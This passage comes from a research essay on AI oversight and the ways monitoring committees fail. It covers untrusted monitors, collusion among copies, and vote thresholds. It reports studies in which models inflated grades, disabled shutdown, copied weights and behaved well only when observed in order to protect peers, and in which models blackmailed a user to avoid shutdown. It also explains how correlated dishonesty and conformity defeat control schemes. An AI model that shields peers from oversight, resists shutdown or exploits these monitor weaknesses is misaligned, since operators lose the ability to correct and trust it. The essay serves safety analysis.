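This would matter less if dishonest models were isolated cases. Suppose developers think that any given model has a 10% chance of being dishonest, and that dishonest monitors never report harmful changes. If the monitor's honesty were independent of the writer's, the monitor would be honest 90% of the time when the writer was dishonest. If honest monitors notice 80% of harmful changes, 72% would be caught overall. Now suppose that most of the risk comes from a shared cause, such as a flaw in training data that both models used. The flaw has an 8% chance of making both models dishonest, and otherwise each has about a 2% chance of becoming dishonest by itself. Each model's overall risk is still about 10%, but when the writer is dishonest, the monitor is also dishonest about 80% of the time. The share of harmful changes caught then falls to about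 16%, which is less than the 30% caught by the weak but honest monitor.

Copies of a model can fail together because they share the same weights. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, and some of them then gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively on questions unrelated to programming. The same kind of training didn't have this effect when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A developer who accidentally rewards one narrow form of cheating might therefore get a model that is also a dishonest monitor.

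Traits can also pass between related models. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on them. The second model picked up the trait, although the researchers had filtered out anything that referred to it. Misaligned behaviour passed on in the same way. They did not see this transfer when the two models started from different base models, which is a reason to choose a monitor with a separate origin. Such a monitor is not always independent, however, because many developers train one model on another's answers (distillation), and a model of any origin can learn bad habits that are plainly visible in those answers.

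Models from different developers have shown similar misconduct. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe earlier experiments in which models from across the industry misbehaved, in some scenarios by blackmailing a user to avoid being shut down. Their newer case studies include frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud. This is some evidence of shared causes, but it doesn't show how often two particular models would be dishonest about the same work.

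Shared weights are less of a problem if dishonesty is sporadic. The models that Betley and colleagues trained misbehaved only some of the time. If a model lapses at random in one run out of a hundred, the copy that checks it will nearly always be behaving well, and untrusted monitoring should work. But if something in the task triggers the lapse, the monitor may lapse too, because it reads the same task.

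### Models that protect the systems they grade

A monitor can also fail by being lenient, even if it shares no plan with the writer. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, in situations where doing the assigned job honestly would get another AI agent shut down. In one scenario, the model graded the other agent on a year of financial results in which the company lost money throughout. The guidelines called for a C, and a C meant shutdown. In another, the model scored 20 of the agent's answers, which the researchers had designed to fail. Other scenarios gave the model access to a settings file that controlled the shutdown, or asked it to clear a server that held the agent's weights.

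All eight models sometimes protected the other agent by inflating scores, disabling the shutdown, copying the weights elsewhere, or behaving properly only when they thought someone was watching. They protected even agents with a record of being uncooperative, though they protected cooperative agents more often. The rate reached 99% in the most extreme case. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026) that the prompts didn't mention protecting the other agent, and that the models learned of the relationship from documents they came across during the task.

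*Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026) repeated the main experiments on five of the models. It confirmed that they protect other agents, and protect cooperative ones more, but it did not consistently reproduce the original rates. The results for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup, their results also differed from those they had published. A developer therefore can't treat any of these rates as a stable property of a model.

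The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, protection of the human did not differ significantly from protection of the AI agent. According to Fortune (2026), the original researchers had suggested that the behaviour came from a general aversion to harming other agents, or perhaps "something resembling AI solidarity". The human comparison favours the general aversion. That is less worrying in the long run than solidarity among machines, but it would still make a model a bad monitor, because the model would be lenient with everyone.

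In the replication, smaller models in the Qwen3.5 family, which ranges from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, tended to protect other agents more, though the trend was uneven. A developer who trusts a monitor because it is too weak to scheme therefore can't assume that it will grade honestly. In 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its written reasoning mentioned the conflict with its instructions and included a justification, so misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation for that model's behavior.

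In OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, later stages of training hardly changed the total amount of misconduct. The rates for four categories of misconduct added up to 16.3%, 17.5% and 15.1% at successive stages. The rate of copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while the rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A developer who tracked only weight copying would have seen a large improvement. These results come from a single small model.

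In a comment on *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a reader defines collusion as secret agreement. By that definition, the models in these experiments weren't colluding, because the agents they protected didn't know about the protection and hadn't agreed to it. Keeping the models from communicating would not have prevented the leniency. Withholding the monitored agent's identity and the consequences of a bad report might help more, since the models knew both.

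The experiments don't closely match untrusted monitoring, because the other agents hadn't tried to harm anyone. They had performed badly or were on a server due for closure. A model might protect such an agent and still report one that commits sabotage. The closest test would show a model harmful work done by its own copy, vary what the model knows about the work's author and the consequences, and count how often it tells a person.

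### Whether different systems would collude

Eric Drexler has long argued that AI systems can be safe together even if none is trustworthy alone. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) lists conditions that make collusion between them easier or harder. A model that monitors a copy of itself meets most of the conditions that make collusion easier.

| What makes collusion easier | A copy monitoring a copy | What Drexler recommends |
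|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Two | Many |
| Partial collusion is enough | The monitor's silence is enough unless a person audits the work | Several critics, any of whom can expose a deception |
| Similar histories and goals | The same weights | Different training and opposed tasks |
| Free communication | The monitor reads everything the writer produces | A few restricted channels |
| Repeated decisions with visible results | Possible if the copies keep records | Fixed models that treat each question as new |
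| Everyone knows the situation | The monitor usually knows its role | Each system learns only what its task requires |

The argument for diverse systems gives little support to untrusted monitoring by a copy. Drexler has accepted in discussion that copies will give the same deceptive answer to the same question, and that designers should sometimes count them as one source of information. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes something closer to an organisation, in which some models compete to propose plans, others compete to find faults, people choose, and specialised systems carry out the plan and monitor progress.

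Drexler claims that *some* arrangement of untrusted systems can make collusion fail, and an example of a bad arrangement doesn't refute that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI safety, rejects the approach more generally. Christiano's *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015) quotes his advice that anyone who can't achieve a goal safely with one AI shouldn't imagine doing it with two or more, and calls this view an important mistake. Yudkowsky has since argued against Drexler that if twenty systems far smarter than people would all do better by cooperating, people shouldn't expect to manoeuvre them into betraying one another. Giving the systems different goals doesn't solve this, because unless one system's gain is exactly another's loss, both may prefer a share of the proceeds of collusion to the outcome people want.

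Adding critics helps only to the extent that they decide independently. Suppose a plot succeeds if no critic reports it, and a critic values its share of a successful plot at 50, its position after reporting at 10, and a failed plot at 0. Silence is then the better choice if the plot has more than a 20% chance of success. With only one other critic, which stays silent 80% of the time, silence is better. With nine others that each independently stay silent 80% of the time, all nine do so only 13% of the time, so reporting is better. But if all ten reason in the same way, a critic that decides to stay silent can expect the rest to do the same, which makes silence the better choice again.

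*A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* argues that AGIs would ally even if they were misaligned with one another. It claims that some methods of reasoning are better than others, so superintelligent systems would all arrive at the same ones. Each could then predict the others from its own conclusions, and they could keep to a bargain without communicating. In a discussion of the argument, *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*, a critic pointed out that colonial powers mostly fought one another instead of uniting against the people they colonised. Someone replied by asking how often that fighting left the colonised better off.

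Neither side has much evidence about systems that far beyond people. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) doubts that earlier AI systems will cooperate by reading each other's code. He expects the systems to be messy, so they will have to judge one another by behaviour, with much the same tools as people use. That is a reasonable ground for hope about models with separate origins, but a much weaker one for copies, which can predict each other without reading any code.

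Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky puts too much weight on what the systems would gain by cooperating. Developers can train many versions of a critic and keep those that raise compelling objections to other systems' proposals. This selects for critics that compete, even if a deal would have served them better. It works only if someone can tell a compelling objection from an empty one. Developers can check a monitor's objections by planting faults and rewarding the monitor for reporting them. However, a monitor trained this way may learn to report only faults that look planted, and it would score the same as one that reports every fault it finds.

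## What happens when the assumption fails a little, and when it fails all at once

No developer can be sure that an assumption holds exactly, so it matters how much protection remains when it is slightly false. Some schemes weaken a little with each participant that turns dishonest, and leave evidence along the way. But a monitor that has learned to report only planted faults offers no protection, and nobody finds out until a real fault gets through.

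A failure can be sudden in two ways. In some schemes, participants can turn dishonest one by one with almost no effect until one more crosses a threshold and reverses the outcome. A single cause, such as a faulty update or a flaw in shared training data, can also make many participants dishonest at once. Either, both or neither can happen, which gives four cases.

| | Protection falls in proportion | Protection disappears at a threshold |
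|---|---|---|
| **Participants turn one at a time** | Ten reviewers each check a tenth of the work, and each one that turns exposes another tenth | Any three of five holders can rebuild a secret. Two corrupt holders learn nothing, and three learn everything |
| **One cause turns many at once** | A faulty update turns four of the ten reviewers overnight and exposes 40% of the work | A committee of nine includes five copies of one model, and a flaw in that model decides every vote |

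Classical results on Byzantine faults give the thresholds but treat the number of dishonest participants as fixed. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that among AI agents this number can change while the system runs, as one compromised agent infects others or an attack on a supplier takes effect. A ten-member committee that can tolerate four compromised members over a year may have six compromised in an afternoon.

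### Larger votes have steeper thresholds

Suppose that voters choose between two answers, err independently and are equally accurate. The table gives the chance that the majority is right.

| Accuracy of each voter | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 51% | 58% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 49% | 42% | 26% |
| 45% | 16% | 0.1% |

With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the expected number of right votes is about five more than half, and chance typically moves the count by about five either way. With 1,001 voters, the expected number is about 50 more than half, and chance typically moves the count by only about 16. As voters' accuracy falls past 50%, a larger vote therefore goes more abruptly from nearly always right to nearly always wrong.

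Dishonest members have the same effect as a fall in accuracy. Take a committee of 101 in which honest members are right 90% of the time and dishonest ones always vote for the wrong answer. With 30 dishonest members, the majority is almost never wrong. With 40 it is right 96% of the time, with 45 about half the time, and with 50, when every honest member has to be right, 0.5% of the time. Anyone watching only the verdicts would see 30 members turn without any effect. (A chain of overseers has a similar threshold in its starting error rate.)

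Real models make many of the same errors, so a vote among them behaves like a vote among far fewer models, and its reliability falls more gradually as the assumption weakens. This gradual decline offers little reassurance, because whatever causes the shared errors may also make many of the models dishonest at once.

### A safety limit that rises steadily and then becomes empty

Consensus sampling, which delivers an output only if enough models find it about equally likely, can fail gradually or all at once. With five models, three of them assumed safe (s = 3), and at most 100 rounds, it limits the risk of an unsafe output to 100 times the safe models' average risk. If each safe model has a risk of 1 in a million, that limit is 1 in 10,000.

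Now let one of the three get worse, so that its risk is x in a million. The limit becomes

100 × (1 + 1 + x) / 3 in a million.

The limit is 4 in 10,000 if x is 10, and 34 in 10,000 if x is 100. It keeps rising in a straight line until x reaches about 30,000, a risk of 3%, where it passes 100% and no longer rules anything out. Even without being hostile, a model that is careless on 3% of prompts of a certain kind leaves the developer with no guarantee for those prompts.

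If only two models are safe, the third-safest may be unsafe every time, so the theorem gives no protection. The outcome then depends on whether the three dishonest models coordinate. Suppose all three always produce the same harmful text, which the two safe models would almost never write. Each round delivers that text with a probability of about one third, and good outputs never get through because three models give them no probability. The user has a 98% chance of receiving the harmful text within ten rounds. But if the three dishonest models each produce a different harmful text, no text has the support of three models, and the sampler refuses almost everything.

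A developer who fears that only two models are safe can set s to 2, which restores the limit of 1 in 10,000 but makes the sampler refuse more often. Kalai and colleagues note that the sampler always abstains when s = 0, and that when s equals the number of models it never abstains and returns the output of a model picked at random. A developer annoyed by refusals could end them by raising s to 5, but if three of the five models were dishonest, they would then write 60% of the answers.

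### One agent and five misleading peers

In these calculations, the honest participants stick to their own judgment, but language models often change their answers after reading what the others have written.

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent make the final decision after reading answers from five peers, each with a one-sentence reason. They instructed between zero and five of the peers to argue for a particular wrong answer. All six agents in a run used the same model. The table shows how often the deciding agent correctly answered one set of questions about gender, where the text doesn't contain enough information, so the right answer is "unknown".

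| Misleading peers | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 100% |
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 96% | 91% |
| 3 | 83% | 78% |
| 4 | 38% | 61% |
| 5 | 17% | 30% |

GPT-4o stayed accurate when a minority of its five peers were misleading, but its accuracy began to fall at three and collapsed at four. This is roughly what we would expect if it counted its own view as a sixth vote, since three misleading peers would then produce a tie and four a majority. Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model, lost accuracy from the first misleading peer onwards but kept more of it against four or five than GPT-4o did. The reasoning model o4-mini also had a threshold. On similar questions about race, it was right 99% of the time against two misleading peers and 67% against three.

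The threshold isn't always a majority. When the text contained the answer, Qwen2.5 14B's score fell from 83% with no misleading peers to 65% with two and 40% with three.

An assumption that at most two of five peers are dishonest also leaves out how much each peer writes and how persuasive it is, both of which affect the deciding agent. When a single misleading peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points on questions whose answer was in the text. More capable peers also misled it more. On yes-or-no questions about whether a task needed an outside tool, three misleading copies of Qwen2.5 14B cut the deciding 14B model's accuracy from 57% to 9%, while three misleading copies of the weaker 7B model cut it only to 39%.

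### Groups that flip and stay flipped

When every agent sees every other agent's opinion, one shift in opinion can cause more. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied groups of 50 copies of a model choosing between two opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw the others' current opinions and chose which of the two to support. It had no memory and didn't see its own earlier choice. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions.

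A single formula fitted nearly all the results. Let m be the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B, so that m runs from −1 to 1. An agent then picks A with probability

½ (1 + tanh[β(m + h)]),

where tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h is the model's own leaning towards A. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours. A magnet can stay magnetised after the outside field that magnetised it has gone, an effect called *hysteresis*. A group of agents can do the same if β is above 1 and the leaning is weak enough. Both a majority for A and a majority for B can then sustain themselves.

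Suppose, as an invented example, that β = 2 and h = 0.2. An agent facing an even split picks A 69% of the time. Left alone, the group ends up about 99% for A. But if more than about 71% of the agents start out supporting B, the majority's influence outweighs the agents' leaning toward A, and the group settles at about 94% for B.

Now add stubborn agents who support B whatever happens. By the researchers' equations, which ignore chance fluctuations, the 50 ordinary agents respond as follows.

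| Stubborn supporters of B | Ordinary agents supporting A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 19 | 85% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 0 again, after removing all 20 | 6% |

The twentieth stubborn agent has a far larger effect than the nineteen before it, and removing all twenty doesn't undo the change. But only three stubborn supporters of A would be needed to return this group to its original state, because the group leans toward A.

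In one experiment with Gemma 3 27B and a pair of opinions on how to classify gender, 35 stubborn agents flipped the opinion of a group of 50, and the group kept its new opinion after they left. When the pair was about renewable versus fossil energy, even 225 stubborn agents produced no lasting change. Lasting flips were possible for about 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B and a small version of Gemini 2.5, and for about 30% with GPT-5 mini.

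De Marzo and colleagues also report that in some cases committed dissenters could tip a group when they made up less than 10% of it. Their formula gives thresholds that low for tipping a group against its leaning only when β is below about 1.5 and the leaning is slight. The groups that so few dissenters can turn are therefore mostly those that already had little preference.

In this work, a group is "misaligned" when it supports the opposite of the opinion it would reach from an even start. The opinion pairs include immigration policy, gun ownership, and cats versus dogs, and for many of them neither side is wrong. The agents also saw no arguments and had no task. The experiments show that conformity can override a group's own leaning, but not that it would make a group give up a correct answer or a safety rule.

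### A group that recovers, and a correct majority that loses

Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, tested a task closer to oversight and found no lasting flip. Twelve copies of Llama 3.1 8B decided whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. The agents met in pairs, remembered their last five encounters, and had instructions that rewarded them for matching their partners. Some of the 12 then became adversaries that always voted to dismiss.

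The honest agents' average probability of dismissing the alert rose gradually, from 61% with two adversaries to 66% with four and 68% with five. After the researchers replaced six adversaries with honest agents, the average returned close to its original level, whether the attack had lasted 5 rounds or 30.

Both results follow from how strongly one agent's shift moves the others. A small shift in the group grows until the group flips if it causes a larger shift in the next round, and dies away if it causes a smaller one. In the formula of De Marzo and colleagues, β is the largest possible ratio of one shift to the previous one, so lasting flips need β above 1. Magistrali and Shani put an upper limit of 0.90 on that ratio for their monitors, though its uncertainty range extends above 1.

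The average recovery also hid some relapses. In a separate test, the researchers removed the adversaries once at least three quarters of the honest agents had chosen to dismiss for three rounds in a row. In all four runs, the remaining agents left that state and later returned to it.

A group can settle on a wrong answer even when most of its members start out right. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, Fukushima (2026) had groups of 32 agents judge claims about climate, with each agent reading only some of the others' messages. Measurements on single agents had suggested that a wrong consensus would become impossible once agents read messages from fewer than 6.4 of the 31 others on average. In 1,414 runs, this prediction failed. Even when 75% of the agents started out right, the group reached the correct answer only 28% to 45% of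 the time.

The cause was the wording of the claims. Before reading any messages, the 8-billion-parameter model tended to accept whatever a claim asserted, and most of the claims that Fukushima had selected were false. The calculation reproduced the results once it included each claim's own effect on the model. A 70-billion-parameter model didn't show this tendency. For the smaller model, an honest majority of three quarters was too small on some questions, and counting honest agents couldn't have identified those questions.

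### Agreement experiments that seem to contradict each other

Experiments that cast language models as the Byzantine generals have produced very different results. Some groups failed with no traitors, and one succeeded when six of its seven members were traitors.

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. The agents had no preferred number, but they had to choose one that an honest agent had started with. With no dishonest agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded within 50 rounds. The larger of two Qwen3 models succeeded 67% of the time and the smaller 16%. Merely warning the larger model that dishonest agents might be present reduced its success rate from 75% to 59%.

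Anand and Pappas used a similar task in their experiments, with 15 honest copies of a small Llama model and a varying number of dishonest ones. The classical bound allows six dishonest agents among 21, but in 30 runs with those numbers, the honest agents never all agreed.

These failures don't contradict the theorem, because the agents were improvising instead of following a suitable procedure. Anand and Pappas largely fixed the problem with a few lines of ordinary code. Before each honest agent chose its next number, the code discarded the highest and lowest values that agent had received, removing as many from each end as there were dishonest agents. Agreement rose to nearly 100% and stayed there even with more dishonest agents than the bound allows. However, the dishonest agents were proposing extreme values, which the code removes. An adversary that proposed moderate values might have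 got past it.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported the success with six out of seven. In its first experiments, groups of seven answered ten school mathematics problems, and the group's answer was right 70% to 90% of the time, depending on who could talk to whom. On ten questions that tested safety judgments, it was right 10% to 90% of the time.

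The six "malicious" agents were copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo with the same helpful instructions as the one honest agent, GPT-4o mini, so they weren't trying to mislead anyone. Before any discussion, the seven agents' average accuracy on the mathematics problems was between 63% and 71%, which means more than half of the "malicious" answers must have been right. In the terms used here, these agents were honest but less competent, so the experiment provides little evidence about dishonest majorities.

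In a later experiment by Zheng and colleagues, only one agent in seven started with the right answer, but the group still reached it on all ten problems. It succeeded because a probe estimated from a model's internal activity whether its answer was correct, and the group favoured the answer with the highest estimate instead of the one with the most supporters. Ten hand-picked problems are very few, but the result shows how a good check can make the number of honest agents unimportant.

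Another version of the method has agents state their own confidence, which is easy to abuse. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, added one agent that gave poor answers and always claimed to be 100% confident. In a group of seven that included this dishonest agent, the four strong agents' accuracy on 100 harder mathematics problems fell from about 80% before the exchange to between 41% and 50% after it, which was more damage than six weak agents had done.

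### Whether checkable answers make the fraction matter less

The honest fraction may matter less when participants can check the answers, which could explain the mixed results. A participant who can verify a solution doesn't need to know how many others support it. Mathematical answers are easier to check than safety judgments, and Zheng and colleagues' first results were steadier on mathematics.

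Results from Lee and colleagues' alternative method support the idea. Each agent scores every answer it receives, ignoring the sender's stated confidence, then discards a few of the lowest-scoring answers and revises its own. In their hardest test, four copies of GPT-5.6-sol and three adversaries worked on competition mathematics problems. The honest majority was right 93% of the time with this method and 10% when agents relied on stated confidence. The honest agents were still a majority, but three adversaries out of seven exceeds the classical one-third bound. The adversaries only repeated a weaker model's wrong answers, and subtler errors would presumably have been harder to reject.

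Other results count against the explanation. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into teams of two to five. On a scale of 0 to 100, performance fell by 22.6 points in programming, 9.9 in mathematics, 5.4 in judging texts and 4.7 in translation. The drop was largest on the tasks with the most checkable answers. Part of this may come from the scoring, since one wrong line can make a program fail completely but barely changes the quality of a translation.

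Team structure mattered too. Teams that passed work along a line lost 23.7 points on average, while those in which a higher-level agent compared several versions lost 5.5. In the linear teams, the faulty agent wrote the code. Running a program can expose its errors, but this helps only if a later agent runs it and has the power to reject it.

Ko and colleagues' results on science and mathematics questions fit this reading. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 54% with no misleading peers to 41% with three and 20% with five. The questions had definite answers, but the researchers told the deciding agent to answer based on its peers' responses, without explaining its reasons, so it had little opportunity to work the problem out.

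Even when an answer can be checked, some honest participant must actually check it, be able to recognise an error, and have a way to overrule the others. When all three conditions hold, a scheme can move from needing an honest majority towards needing one honest and competent participant. None of these experiments varied only how checkable the answers were, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### What operators would notice

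Operators can easily see some failures coming if they log individual votes, not just verdicts. In the committee of 101, the average number of right votes falls from 91 with no dishonest members to 73 with 20 and 55 with 40, while the verdicts stay almost perfect. The votes therefore show the margin shrinking long before dishonest members reach the threshold. This works only if dishonest members vote dishonestly on ordinary questions. If they wait for the one question they care about, the margin doesn't shrink until then.

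The security-alert experiments suggest that logs from before an attack can also provide warning. Magistrali and Shani used such logs to measure how each agent responded to its peers, then used those measurements to predict the honest agents' average behaviour under attack. The predictions were within one percentage point for two, four and five adversaries. The test was easier than this sounds, because a constant guess of 65% would also have met the researchers' target of five points. Still, the logs were more informative than testing an agent alone, which overestimated the group's normal dismissal rate by 18 points.

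Failures that end in abstention or deadlock are hard to miss. When Berdoz and colleagues added one to four dishonest agents to eight honest ones, the group usually ran out of time and rarely stopped with an invalid result. Consensus sampling likewise abstains on nearly everything when three of five models are dishonest but don't coordinate. Nobody receives a bad answer when a system deadlocks or abstains, provided that the operators treat this as a sign that the assumption may have failed. If they instead loosen the rule until answers come through again, they remove the protection when they need it.

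Failures are most likely to go unnoticed when many participants turn together and in the same direction. Votes are then unanimous, refusals are rare, and every sign operators would use to detect a divided committee looks normal. Testing members one at a time may not help either because, as De Marzo and colleagues point out, an agent in a flipped group can still give its usual answer when asked alone.

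A committee can go wrong unnoticed even when every member is honest. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five agents discuss 12 policy questions for 20 rounds, with all randomness removed so that repeating a discussion gave exactly the same result. When they changed a question's wording or formatting but not its meaning, the committee often reached a different decision. Each transcript looked reasonable by itself, so someone reading only one would have had no reason to suspect that the decision depended on such trivial details.

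Operators can detect this instability by asking the same question in several ways. Shimao and colleagues also found that decisions were often more stable when the agents judged without discussion, and that the committee's path varied less when agents could see fewer earlier arguments. But repeated questioning detects only instability. If all five members share a flaw, they may give the same wrong answer to every version of the question.
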